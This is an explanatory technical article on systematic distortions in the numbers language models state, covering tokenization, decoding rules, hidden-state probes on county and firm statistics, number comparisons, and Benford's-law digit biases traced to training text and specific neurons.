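# Systematic distortions in the numbers language models state

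## Stated numbers, implicit estimates and how the two are compared

When someone asks a language model for a quantity, such as a city's population, a river's length or a mark out of ten for an essay, the number it writes is its stated number. Researchers can also derive an implicit estimate of the same quantity from the probabilities the model gives to answers it did not write, from its internal activations, or from comparisons, such as which of two cities it picks as larger without giving a population for either. Stated numbers and implicit estimates often differ, and some of the differences follow a pattern.

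Five distortions recur in the experiments. Heaping means that answers fall on a few values, usually round ones, more often than the quantities themselves would. Anchoring means that a number in the prompt pulls the answer towards it despite having little or no relevance. Models also favour certain digits and integers, even where no answer is better than another. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a chat model gave 42 in 78% of 200 replies to a request for a random integer from 1 to 100. Sensitivity to units and wording means that the quantity a model states changes when the question changes only in form, say from kilometres to miles. Range compression means that stated numbers vary less than the quantities they describe, so high values come out too low and low values too high.

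### How a model writes a number

Language models read and write tokens, the units of text in a fixed vocabulary, and model families divide numbers into tokens differently. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and the latest open GPT models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits and split longer numbers into groups. Llama 3.1 8B, which *IGC* (2025) examined, groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The token 123 stands for 1.23 million in that number and for 123 thousand in 123456, and the network cannot determine which without information about how many digits follow. Singh and Strouse (2024) found in *Tokenization counts* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did arithmetic much more accurately when commas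 forced the groups to start from the right.

At each step the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The probability of a whole number is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, times the probability that the model then stops. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, writes this, for a number $n$ with tokens $v_1, v_2, \dots$, as

$$P(n) = \prod_i P(v_i \mid \text{prompt}, v_{<i}) \times P(\text{stop} \mid \text{prompt}, v)$$

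and adds up the result over the ways of spelling $n$ that he scores, with and without a leading space. The stopping factor keeps the answers apart. In a model with one token per digit, 17 begins with the token for 1, so without that factor the probability of 1 would include the probability of 17. The values $P(n)$, rescaled to sum to 1 over the valid answers, form the answer distribution. Researchers can compute it exactly when the range is small; otherwise they put the same question many times and count the replies.

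A decoding rule then turns the distribution into one answer. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and setting a parameter called temperature below 1 gives the likely tokens a larger share. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) notes that greedy decoding only approximates the most probable answer. Suppose a model with one token per digit gives 0.40 to the answer 50 and 0.15 each to 41, 43, 46 and 48. The probability that the first digit is 4 is 0.60, so greedy decoding writes 4 and ends on a number less than half as probable as 50.

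### A worked example

Suppose that someone asks a model how many people came to a meeting, and that the model has this answer distribution:

| Answer | 40 | 43 | 45 | 47 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The mode, or most likely answer, is 40. The median is 45, because the cumulative probability is 0.45 at 43 and passes 0.5 at 45. The mean is 0.35 × 40 + 0.10 × 43 + 0.25 × 45 + 0.12 × 47 + 0.18 × 50, or about 44.2. A decoder that returns the mode will always output 40. This stated number is round, and the decoding rule alone puts it more than four people below the mean of the distribution.

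Which of the three figures is best depends on the penalty for error. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, give the standard result: the mean is the best answer under squared error, the median under absolute error, and the mode when only an exact hit counts. If the distribution above described the real uncertainty, an answer of 40 would have an expected squared error of 31.0, against 13.5 for the mean, and it would still have the best chance of being exactly right. *RELISH* (2026) writes the ordinary procedure as

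$$\hat{y}(x) = \text{float}\left(\arg\max_{y} \, p(\text{str}(y) \mid x)\right)$$

which means: find the most probable string for the input $x$, then read that string as a number. Numerical distance appears nowhere in the rule. Probability on 41 lends no support to 40, any more than probability on 4,000 does.

The roundness here comes partly from the model's own probabilities. Multiples of five hold 0.78 of the probability before decoding, so plain sampling would produce them in 78% of replies. If each answer is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 in effect squares the five probabilities and rescales them, which raises the share of multiples of five to 90%. Greedy decoding raises it to 100%. A researcher who only counts round replies therefore measures the combined effect of the model and the decoder.

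### Four kinds of implicit estimate

The mean or median of the answer distribution is the easiest implicit estimate to obtain, since it needs no extra training. It is the average or middle answer the model would give over many draws from the same prompt. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean with the mode, the most likely score, on tasks where language models grade texts, for instance from 1 to 9, and people have said which of two texts is better. The mean agreed with the human choice more often than the mode did in 92 of 120 cases. Ties account for part of the difference. When the models scored texts one at a time, the modes were equal in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. In those tied pairs, the text with the higher mean was the one people preferred 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B.

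This estimate has two weak points. Song and Bahri warn that a tiny probability on an absurd answer can distort the mean. Moving one thousandth of the probability in the worked example to 45,000 roughly doubles the mean, to 89, while the median stays at 45. Reasoning before the answer also changes the distribution. Wang and colleagues found that scores spread much less once the judge had written a short explanation, because the model had already committed to one line of argument. The mean after reasoning therefore depends on that argument as well as on the question.

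Researchers can also estimate a quantity from a model's hidden states, which are the vectors of activations at a given layer and position in the text. They fit a linear probe, $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$, to the hidden states $h$ for items whose true values are known, then test it on items left out of the fit. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) did this with county and company statistics and got estimates closer to the true values than those in the models' text. A probe of this sort measures how much information about the true quantity a linear formula can extract from the activations. However, its estimates also reflect the usual level and spread of the true values in its training set. The model was not given those values before it wrote its answer, so a better score for the probe does not by itself show that the model contained the better number and failed to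 write it.

A different kind of probe predicts the model's own output. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers to continue and drew 100 continuations for each. They then trained small neural networks to predict the greedy answer, the mean and the median from hidden states that precede the first digit of the answer. One part of the probe predicts the power of ten and another predicts the value at that scale. They chose Llama-2-7B because it uses one token per digit, so the size of a number is settled only late in generation. The greedy answer was the hardest of the three to predict, perhaps because it is a by-product of step-by-step decoding. The probe is not trained on true values, so a perfect one would reproduce every error in the model's answers. Piskorz and colleagues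 therefore report the distance to the model's output and the distance to the true value separately.

Researchers can compare a model's choices with its stated numbers using only text, for example by asking which of two rivers is longer and checking the answer against the lengths the same model states. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to ten attributes, including building heights and stadium capacities, in ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It presents each pair in six wordings and both orders. Averaged over the attributes, the ranking implied by a model's stated numbers was right more often than its direct choice. The choices depended partly on the order in which the items were mentioned and on how famous they were. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the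 model favoured. For the smallest models, a simple regression on surface cues predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did.

Language models were better at comparing quantities that seldom appear in print than at estimating them. In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) asked seven commercial and open models how much weight eight Japanese and South Korean parties gave to various policy issues. They checked the replies against the Manifesto Project, which codes the share of each party's manifesto devoted to each issue. When asked which of four parties stressed an issue most, the models were right 58.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the best fixed guess. When asked to place one party on a four-level scale, they were right 22.4% of the time, below the 37.9% a fixed guess would have scored. They tended to rate issues too high, calling an issue a moderate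 or core priority in 72.2% of cases, against 33.7% in the coded data. The levels they assigned still held information about the parties' order. Ranking the parties by those levels identified the right extreme in 52.8% of 36 usable cases, compared with 60.0% for direct comparison in the same cases.

Attia and Chudziak trace the contrast with Lehmann and colleagues to the training text. River lengths often appear there as numbers. Manifesto shares hardly ever do, but remarks that one party cares more about welfare than another are common. This explanation fits both results, but neither group tested it by varying the training text, and 36 cases is a small sample. The limit on what comparisons can show is more certain. Choices between pairs can reveal that stated numbers are inconsistent, but they can't show the size of the error unless some of the items have known values. For example, stated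 values of 10, 20, 30 and 40 fit the same ranking as 61, 62, 63 and 64.

### Why none of these is the model's belief

The implicit estimate is not necessarily closer than the stated number to what the model really thinks. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) consider three ways in which researchers assign degrees of confidence to a model: asking for a percentage, repeating the question and counting the answers, and reading off the output probabilities. They argue that even if models have degrees of confidence, these methods may fail to track them. Output probabilities are assigned to tokens, so the 0.35 in the worked example is the probability that the text "40" comes next, not 35% confidence that exactly forty people came. People write 40 when they mean "about forty", and a model trained on their writing may put probability on 40 for the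 same reason.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes that an internal representation counts as belief-like to the degree that it meets four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A linear probe trained on true values can do well on accuracy and leave use untested, because the information it decodes from a hidden state may not affect what the network writes. Lehmann and colleagues also noticed that different prompts sometimes drew different values for the same attribute from the same model, so there is not always one number to find. A gap between a stated number and an implicit estimate is best read as a disagreement between two measurements that both contain errors.

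### Distances between distributions, and where a distortion comes from

Some distortions show up in the whole answer distribution better than in any single answer. The usual measure of distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the total variation distance,

$$TV(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_n |P(n) - Q(n)|$$

which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. It equals the share of probability that one would have to move to turn $P$ into $Q$. The distribution in the worked example lies 0.20 from an even spread over the same five answers. It lies 0.65 from the output of a decoder that always states 40. The measure ignores how far the probability moves: a shift from 40 to 43 counts as much as a shift from 40 to 4,000, so a study of anchors needs some measure of distance along the number line as well.

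Such comparisons can help to locate the origin of a distortion, because developers train a model in stages and sometimes publish checkpoints (saved copies of the network's parameters) from more than one stage. The base checkpoint is saved after pretraining, when the model has learned only to predict text. The tuned checkpoint is saved after post-training, which can include instruction tuning on example replies, training on human preferences between replies, and reinforcement learning.

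One possible source of distortion is how often different numbers appear in the pretraining text. Writers use some numbers far more than others, and a network that predicts their writing well will reproduce the imbalance. If this causes a distortion, the distortion should already appear in the base checkpoint, and the model should favour numbers that are frequent in its training corpus. Altering the corpus, retraining the model and finding that the distortion changed would be stronger evidence than either of these observations.

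The other possible cause is post-training. The evidence for it is a distortion that appears or grows between the base and tuned checkpoints of one model. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests how well models draw random values from a given distribution, compares the base and tuned versions of three models and finds that tuning reduced the variety of the output in most cases. The base versions, however, sometimes produced values outside the permitted set. The prompt format alone could also shift the numbers in such comparisons, because a base checkpoint continues a text while a tuned one replies in a chat. Ansari deals with this by writing the opening of the tuned model's reply, so that both checkpoints produce the number at the same point.

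A distortion can come from both pretraining and post-training. For example, an integer may be slightly favored in the pretraining text, and post-training may then enlarge that preference. In that case the preference already appears in the base checkpoint, and any increase after tuning is what post-training added. Similarity to human answers does little to show which stage is responsible, because people wrote most of the pretraining text and also supplied many of the examples and ratings that developers use in post-training.

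## County statistics that a model's hidden states give better than its text

A linear probe on a model's hidden states can rank American counties by late mortgage payments or number of businesses far better than the model's written answers do. For population, the written answers are slightly better. Both results come from a Bank of England working paper by Buckmann and colleagues, which compares written answers with probe estimates on 46 statistics about regions and companies.

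### Data, prompt and probe

The regional data cover 3,142 US counties, 401 German districts, 374 UK districts and 244 EU regions, all for 2019. A fifth dataset holds 2022 financial figures for 1,986 listed US firms. Each dataset has between seven and thirteen statistics, ranging from common ones such as unemployment to obscure ones such as burglaries per 100,000 people. All the figures are older than the models' 2023 training cut-offs, so the models may have seen the true values.

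Most of the results concern Llama 3 8B. The researchers gave it an unfinished sentence of the form "The {variable} in {region} in {year} was" and took the number from its continuation. They also tried a direct question, a prompt with five worked examples, and an instruction to think carefully. The unfinished sentence gave the most accurate written answers on average, so a badly chosen prompt does not obviously explain their errors.

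For the probe, they took the hidden state at the last token of the same sentence, before the model had written anything. At layer 25 of the model's 32 layers this is a vector $h$ of 4,096 numbers. Ridge regression then finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the true value for place $i$. The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a formula with 4,096 weights could fit a few hundred districts perfectly and be useless for any other district. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty, $\alpha$, by testing candidates within the training data, and they took logarithms of skewed statistics such as population before fitting.

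Neighbouring counties resemble each other, so the probe could score well on a random split by giving each test county a value close to its neighbours'. Buckmann and colleagues therefore put all of a state's counties in the same set, either training or test. They did the same with German government districts, UK regions and EU countries. In each round they trained the probe on about four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, and they repeated the full procedure 25 times.

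The score is Spearman's rank correlation, which is calculated by ranking the places by their true values and again by the estimates, then correlating the two sets of ranks. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The researchers preferred ranks because the numbers they extracted from the text still included some outliers after cleaning. For the market value of US firms, the written answers score 0.83 by rank but only 0.50 by ordinary correlation. Ranks don't reflect level or spread, so the results show how well each method orders places and firms, but not whether its figures are too high, too low or too close together.

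### Common statistics and obscure ones

Some of the scores for Llama 3 8B were:

| Statistic | Written answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Population, US counties | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Unemployment rate, US counties | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Personal income per head, US counties | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Mortgages 90 or more days late, US counties | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people, US counties | 0.03 | 0.69 |
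| Total assets, US firms | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Price-to-book ratio, US firms | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Government employees per 1,000 people, German districts | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Burglaries per 100,000 people, EU regions | −0.43 | 0.55 |

Of the 46 statistics, the probe scored higher on 39, the text scored higher on six, and they tied on average house prices in UK districts. The probe's lead was usually largest where the text did worst. For example, the written answers tended to rank EU regions with more burglaries below those with fewer, while the probe's ranking was moderately good. The text did best on figures that people publish and repeat often. It gave the exact population of many counties, especially large ones, which the probe could not do.

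Buckmann and colleagues repeated the comparison on the US counties and firms with three other models, Llama 3.2 1B, Phi-3-mini and Llama 3 70B. The probes improved steadily with model size, while the written answers improved less steadily. The probes' average lead over the written answers was largest in the two smallest models, but it was still 0.16 on the correlation scale for the 8B and 70B models.

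The lead varies a lot between statistics. In the detailed results for Llama 3 8B, businesses per 100,000 people and firms' cost-to-revenue ratio account for more than two fifths of the total lead across the 18 US statistics. For both, the written answers contained almost no information about the order of the counties, while the hidden states gave a useful ranking. Without those two, the average lead falls to 0.10, so the typical gain is moderate.

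The researchers also scored counties within a single state, using states with at least 50 counties. The probe still beat the text in most of these states on every statistic they could test except population, so its lead doesn't come only from differences between rich and poor states.

### Written answers that repeat

The written county statistics, except for population, cluster on a few values, so many counties get exactly the same number though their true values differ. The probe's estimates spread out smoothly and almost never match the true figure exactly. Buckmann and colleagues usually found several different written answers within a state, so the clusters aren't just one figure per state. They add that Li and colleagues noticed similar clustering in a 2024 study of what language models know about cities and regions.

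The model may repeat answers because it learned from text in which people round their estimates, or because it memorized a national average and uses it everywhere. The second explanation would fit its answers on hospital beds per 1,000 inhabitants, which were the same for every German district, whether or not the average is round. The working paper and its appendix give the number of distinct answers in each state but not whether those answers are round. Distinguishing the two explanations would require listing the repeated answers and checking their last digits. If true unemployment rates to one decimal place have evenly spread last digits, about a fifth of them end in .0 or .5. A much larger share among the written answers would be evidence of rounding.

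Decoding could also make the written numbers cluster. Suppose a model gives one county probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 for unemployment rates of 3.5%, 4% and 5%, and gives another county 0.20, 0.42 and 0.38. The means are 4.15% and 4.28%, but a decoder that returns the most probable answer writes 4% for both. A linear probe could still pick up the small difference between the hidden states. It is unknown whether this happened in the county data, because the study compares text with probes and does not report the model's answer distributions.

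Clustering alone would not explain the low scores in any case. When several places share an answer, the rank correlation gives all of them the average of their ranks. If the shared answers are otherwise in the right order, and a fraction $p_j$ of the places gets answer $j$, the best possible score in a large dataset is

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - \sum_j p_j^3}$$

A model that used only five values for the 3,142 counties, each equally often, could still score as high as 0.98. The limit is much lower only when one answer is far more common than the others. If 90% of the counties get one value and 10% get another, the best possible score is 0.52. A score of 0.03, as for businesses per 100,000 people, means either that nearly all the answers were identical or that the model gave different answers but matched them to the wrong counties.

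### Longer reasoning did not close the gap

A model may have the relevant knowledge but need to reason before it can combine it into an answer. Buckmann and colleagues tested this with QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length before answering, and Qwen 2.5 32B, the ordinary model it is based on. They asked both models direct questions about the US counties and firms, using samples of 500 per statistic. They also trained a probe on the hidden states of Qwen 2.5.

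QwQ, a reasoning model, wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with eight for Qwen 2.5. Its reasoning about late mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, included two different figures for the national rate and discussion of the local economy and possible damage from Hurricane Sandy. QwQ did much better than Qwen 2.5 on the three county statistics where Qwen 2.5 was weakest, but was not consistently better on the others. The working paper's introduction claims that QwQ outperformed Qwen 2.5, but the results section supports that only for some statistics. The probe beat both models' written answers on most of the statistics.

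QwQ-32B is an early reasoning model, and newer ones may do better. The researchers also did not train a probe on QwQ's own hidden states after it had reasoned. If reasoning changes the information in those states as well as the text, a probe on Qwen 2.5 would not detect the change.

### Does the probe read out an estimate or make a new one?

Because the probe is trained on true values, its accuracy may not show that the model "knows" more than it writes. The hidden state for a county might represent its wealth, its size and whether it is rural. A regression trained on true unemployment rates could learn to estimate unemployment from those general features, even if the language model itself never combines them that way.

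We can test this objection by giving the regression fewer true values to learn from. With only 25 labelled places or firms, it still beat the text on most statistics, with an average lead of 5 percentage points. With 50, it beat the text on nearly all of them, according to an earlier version of the paper by Buckmann and colleagues. A regression can't learn a complicated relation from 25 examples, so the useful information must lie along a few strong directions in the hidden states. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because 25 counties may be enough to learn that poor counties have more late mortgages.

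A second check used a generic prompt that contained only a name and a year, such as "Orange County, California in 2019". Nothing in that prompt mentions unemployment, so the model could not have been preparing an answer about it. A probe on these hidden states did worse than the original probe in all four regional datasets, so the full sentence must have brought out some information specific to the statistic. For the US firms, however, the two probes did equally well on most statistics. This fits the objection that the regression may have learned how general facts about a firm relate to its accounts.

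Buckmann and colleagues also tested whether a probe could estimate a statistic without being trained on any true values for it. If the model stored all its estimates in the same form, a probe trained on income, rent and life expectancy should be able to read off unemployment too. They trained a small neural network on all but one of the statistics in a dataset and tested it on the one left out. Its estimates were usually less accurate than the model's text answers. A probe trained on unemployment in the UK and Europe and tested on the US was also less accurate than the text answers on average. So there doesn't seem to be a single direction in the hidden states that represents "the requested number is high" for every statistic.

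Their next method worked much better. They kept the true values of the other statistics and added the model's own written answers for the missing statistic as if those were correct. The network learned to predict these answers from the hidden states. Its predictions ranked places better than the written answers did on almost every statistic, and by 7.2 percentage points on average.

The improvement is possible because the errors in the written answers differ from county to county. If a model overstates the rent in one county and understates it in a similar one, a network fitted to both answers will predict something in between. Stopping training early helps because networks tend to learn broad patterns before they memorise individual errors. An error common to all the written answers would remain, and rank correlation would not detect it if it left the order of the counties unchanged.

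This is the best evidence against the objection, because the regression is never given a true value for the statistic it estimates. It is given true values of other statistics for the same places, though, so it could learn from the true incomes which counties are rich and use that to estimate rents. Those values can't produce the gain alone, since the network trained only on them was usually less accurate than the text. But the researchers do not report results for a network trained only on the written answers, which would show how much the true values contributed.

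In another experiment, the researchers trained the probe on 51 values for US states (counting the District of Columbia) and used it to rank the counties within them. Its rankings were more accurate than those from the model's text for most statistics. In the US, the probe also did better than simply giving each county its state's value, although that method worked well in Germany. For population, the probe's rankings were worse than chance. Buckmann and colleagues found this only in the Llama models, not in the Phi models.

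These tests are strong evidence that the hidden states hold information about the ranking of places that is missing from the written answers. They are weaker evidence that the model had already computed a better estimate of each statistic than the one it wrote. For the county data, some of the information depends on the question asked. For the firms, most of the results could be explained just as well by the probe combining general knowledge.

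The experiments also don't show which stage of training caused the gap. All the Llama and Phi models were tuned checkpoints. Buckmann and colleagues suggest that post-training to discourage made-up answers may have left models less likely or less able to guess. That is plausible, but it needs to be tested on base checkpoints, using the same prompt and a new probe for each checkpoint.

### Comparing two numbers in the prompt

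Models without post-training also show a gap between text and hidden states, though on a different kind of task. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models which of two numbers was larger when only one was in scientific notation, for instance 5.7 × 10² or 580. The models didn't have to recall any facts, because both numbers were in the prompt, and they made no mistakes when the two were in the same notation.

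They first trained linear probes to predict the size of each number from the hidden state at its last token. The target was the number's base-2 logarithm, so an error of 1 means the prediction is off by a factor of two. For Mistral-7B, the median error was about 2.3% of the number's value on their artificial questions and about 19% on numbers in scientific papers. Probes trained on ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation, and vice versa.

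A second type of probe, the ranking probe, used the hidden state at the end of the question to predict which number was larger. Across seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it was right on 93.5% to 98.9% of 1,600 test questions. The models' written answers were right 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When two numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing the size probe's predictions was no better than chance. In four of the seven models, the ranking probe was much more accurate on these close pairs, which suggests that those models had done some comparison of the numbers internally.

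Three of the seven models (Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and OLMo 2) were base checkpoints. Their written answers were right 50.8%, 50.0% and 53.4% of the time, while their ranking probes were all right more than 93% of the time, so the gap can occur without post-training. The four tuned models' written answers were right more often, from 55.1% for Llama 3.1 8B to 70.0% for Qwen3-8B. These results don't show that tuning reduces the gap, because the base and tuned models came from different families or generations and no pair shared the same pretraining.

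Some of the gap comes from how Yuchi and colleagues asked for the written answers. Their prompt contained one solved example, in which the second number was larger, and Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always answered with the second number. When the researchers swapped the numbers in the example, Llama-2-7B answered with the first number every time, because it was copying the position of the answer and ignoring the sizes. All the models improved with up to five examples in which the position of the right answer alternated, but the small models were still near chance when the numbers differed by less than about 7%.

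The probe also learned from 8,000 labelled pairs, while the model had only one example in its prompt. When Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same pairs, the average accuracy of the written answers rose from 57.3% to 91.6%. The ranking probes averaged 96.4% on the original models, so similar training removed most of the gap. The untuned answers show how the models behave for an ordinary user, but they make it look harder than it is to get a model to write the correct comparison.

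The researchers then tested whether better hidden states lead to better answers. During fine-tuning, they added a second training goal that rewarded the model when a probe at a late layer could identify the larger number. Average accuracy rose further, to 94.8%. Mistral-7B improved from 95.7% to 99.3%, but Llama-2-7B hardly changed and Llama 3.1 8B became slightly worse. The average result is consistent with a causal link between what the hidden states represent and what the model writes, but the extra goal changed the network in ways the researchers could not fully separate. Changing a trained model's hidden states while it answers would have tested more directly whether it uses the information the probe finds, but they did not do this.

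### Predicting what the model is about to write

Piskorz and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's own answers. If the true unemployment rate in a county is 6.1% and a model usually writes 4%, a probe like Buckmann and colleagues' should return 6.1%, while one like Piskorz and colleagues' should return 4%. Yuchi and colleagues' ranking probe would apply only if both numbers were in the prompt, and it should then pick 6.1% as the larger. All three probes could do well on the same model, but success for one would not imply success for another.

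Piskorz and colleagues used about 66,000 artificial number series. More than 90% of the time, their probes identified the power of ten of the answer Llama-2-7B was about to give. For series with values between −1 and 1, the probe for the model's average answer had a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average of the series.

They then trained probes to predict the spread of the answers as well as the middle. For this they used quantiles, the values below which a given share of the answers falls. To learn the quantile for a share $\tau$, a probe minimises the pinball loss between its prediction $\hat{q}$ and each sampled answer $y$:

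$$L_\tau(y, \hat{q}) = \max\big(\tau(y - \hat{q}),\ (1 - \tau)(\hat{q} - y)\big)$$

At $\tau = 0.95$, the loss for a prediction that is too low is 19 times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount. The average loss is therefore lowest when about 95% of the answers fall below the prediction. The predicted quantiles give intervals that should contain a known share of the model's answers. On artificial series, the 90% intervals contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of the answers.

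The probes' intervals were less reliable on data unlike their training data. The researchers collected about 45,000 series from 31 real datasets. A probe trained on part of each dataset produced 90% intervals that contained 88.5% of the answers for the remaining series. This share fell to 82.1% for datasets left out of training, and to 67.7% for a probe trained only on artificial series. When a probe's output differs from the model's text on unfamiliar data, the cause may therefore be an error in the probe rather than a disagreement inside the model.

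The study also separates the effect of decoding from the effect of training on true values. On artificial series between −1 and 1, the model's greedy answer had a mean squared error of 0.0668 against the true next value. Averaging 100 sampled answers reduced the error by about 17%, to 0.0555. This improvement came from using the whole answer distribution instead of one decoded number, without training the model or a probe on true values. The probe trained to predict the mean did almost as well, with an error of 0.0562, in a single pass through the model.

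The same comparison on county statistics would help explain the results of Buckmann and colleagues. If the mean of many sampled answers ranked the counties nearly as well as the probe, decoding would account for most of the gap. If the mean did no better than a single written answer, the answer distribution would lack the extra information, and the probe would have to be getting it from parts of the hidden state that do not affect the written number.

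## Number frequencies in training text and the digits models produce

Llama 3 8B repeated the same few values when it wrote county statistics, perhaps partly because of how often different numbers appear in its training text. Small leading digits are more common in text than large ones, and round numbers are more common than their neighbours. A model that predicts text well learns both patterns, and they lead to errors when the true answer to a question follows neither.

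### Benford's law

In 1881 the astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed that the early pages of logarithm tables, which cover numbers beginning with 1, were more worn than the later pages. The physicist Frank Benford checked the pattern in 1938 on more than 20 datasets, and it now carries his name. Benford's law gives the probability that a number begins with the digit $d$ as

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

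which works out as follows:

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

The law holds for quantities that range over several powers of ten and spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, as town populations do. A town of 1,000 people has to double before its population begins with a 2, while a town of 9,000 has to grow by only a ninth to reach 10,000, so fewer towns have populations that begin with a 9 than with a 1. The law doesn't hold for adult heights in centimetres, which cover too narrow a range and nearly all begin with a 1.

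The skew toward small digits fades quickly after the first digit. In numbers that follow Benford's law, the second digit is 0 in 12.0% of cases and 9 in 8.5%, and later digits are almost evenly spread.

### Small digits in the corpus and in the answers

Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, asked whether language models learn this skew and apply it where it does not belong. They first counted digits in Olmo-Mix-1124, the 22.4-terabyte text collection behind the open OLMo 2 models, and found frequencies close to Benford's law. Counting numerals misses many small numbers, because writers of English mostly spell out 1 to 9 and switch to numerals at 10 (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023). Text therefore probably favours small numbers more strongly than the digit counts suggest.

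Shao and colleagues then built a benchmark of seven tasks, drawn mostly from an existing set of mathematics problems. The tasks are addition and subtraction, multiplication, division, evaluating a function, finding a root to the nearest integer, solving a linear equation, and continuing a sequence. Each has more than 1,000 problems. According to the abstract of *Benford's Curse*, the digits of the correct answers are evenly distributed within each task, so each digit from 0 to 9 should make up 10% of a perfect model's output.

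All the open models tested wrote too many small digits, and 1 was the most overused. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, while 8 and 9 were much too rare. This skew is far weaker than that of Benford's law. A model that drew one digit in ten from Benford's law and the other nine uniformly at random would also write about 12% ones.

The skew was much stronger when Shao and colleagues counted only the first incorrect digit in each wrong answer. If the answer should be 5,856 and the model writes 5,156, that digit is 1. For Mistral-7B, the distribution of these digits came close to Benford's law.

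This analysis could not be run on OLMo or Llama 3.1 8B, because those models write several digits in one token. The error analysis therefore omits OLMo, the model family whose training text was counted. Applying the OLMo counts to Mistral assumes that Mistral's unpublished training text has a similar skew, which is likely because Benford's law holds in so many kinds of data.

The digits in the wrong answers could also come from something other than training text. Shao and colleagues chose problems whose correct answers had evenly distributed digits, but this did not control the digits of the wrong answers. Multiplication, division and powers tend to produce numbers that follow Benford's law, so a model that misread one factor and then multiplied correctly would give wrong answers that lean towards small digits even if it had learned nothing about digit frequencies.

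A simpler task in the same study is harder to explain that way. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to double the last number in a list, and the model began its answer by naming that number. For a list ending in 2.95, 1.81, 8.26, it named 1.81 instead of 8.26. It was clearly more accurate when the digit it had to copy was 1 or 2 than when it was 8 or 9. Copying involves no arithmetic, so the error must come from how the model selects or writes numbers.

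### Finding the neurons and removing them

Shao and colleagues used the logit lens to find where in the network the preference for small digits arises. This method multiplies the hidden state at an intermediate layer by the matrix that normally converts the final hidden state into token scores, which gives the prediction the network would make if it stopped at that layer. They applied it to problems on which the model's probabilities were spread widely over the digits. After layers where 1, 3 and 6 were equally likely, the probability of 1 rose faster than that of 3 or 6. The preference for small digits appeared mainly in the last few layers.

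Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons. To compare them, the researchers defined a digit selectivity score. They convert a vector into token scores, rank the whole vocabulary, and compute for each digit $i$

$$DSC_i = \frac{\sum_{j=0}^{9} \text{rank}(j)}{\text{rank}(i)}$$

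If the ten digits take the top ten places and 1 comes first, the ranks sum to 55, so 1 scores 55 (55/1) and the digit in tenth place scores 5.5 (55/10). In the late layers, the scores from the network's running state closely followed the scores from the feed-forward part but hardly followed the scores from attention.

A feed-forward neuron always pushes the hidden state along the same direction, by an amount that depends on the input, so Shao and colleagues could score every neuron's direction without running the model on any problems. Summed over the model, the scores formed a profile that correlated at 0.949 with the digit frequencies in the pretraining data. A high correlation is easy to reach here, because there are only ten digits and both series fall from small digits to large ones. A series that fell in eight equal steps from 1 to 9 would correlate at 0.86 with the digit shares in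 Benford's law.

The researchers then pruned, or switched off, the 0.01% of neurons that were most selective for the digit 1. They did this only while the model was writing digits, and they allowed it to write nothing else at those points. They tested four models on four of the tasks. The table gives two results for each model:

| Model and task | Share of 1s before | Share of 1s after | Answers corrected, as a share of all | Change in accuracy, points |
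|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, functions | 16.26% | 11.23% | 1.36% | +0.23 |
| Llama-2-7B, roots | 11.91% | 6.6% | 0.19% | +0.15 |
| Mistral-7B, roots | 21.64% | 10.70% | 0.35% | −0.08 |
| Mistral-7B, sequences | 11.90% | 10.71% | 0.54% | −1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, equations | 15.85% | 14.13% | 5.05% | +0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sequences | 14.06% | 12.43% | 4.73% | +1.34 |
| Gemma2-9B, functions | 13.66% | 12.42% | 1.69% | −0.40 |
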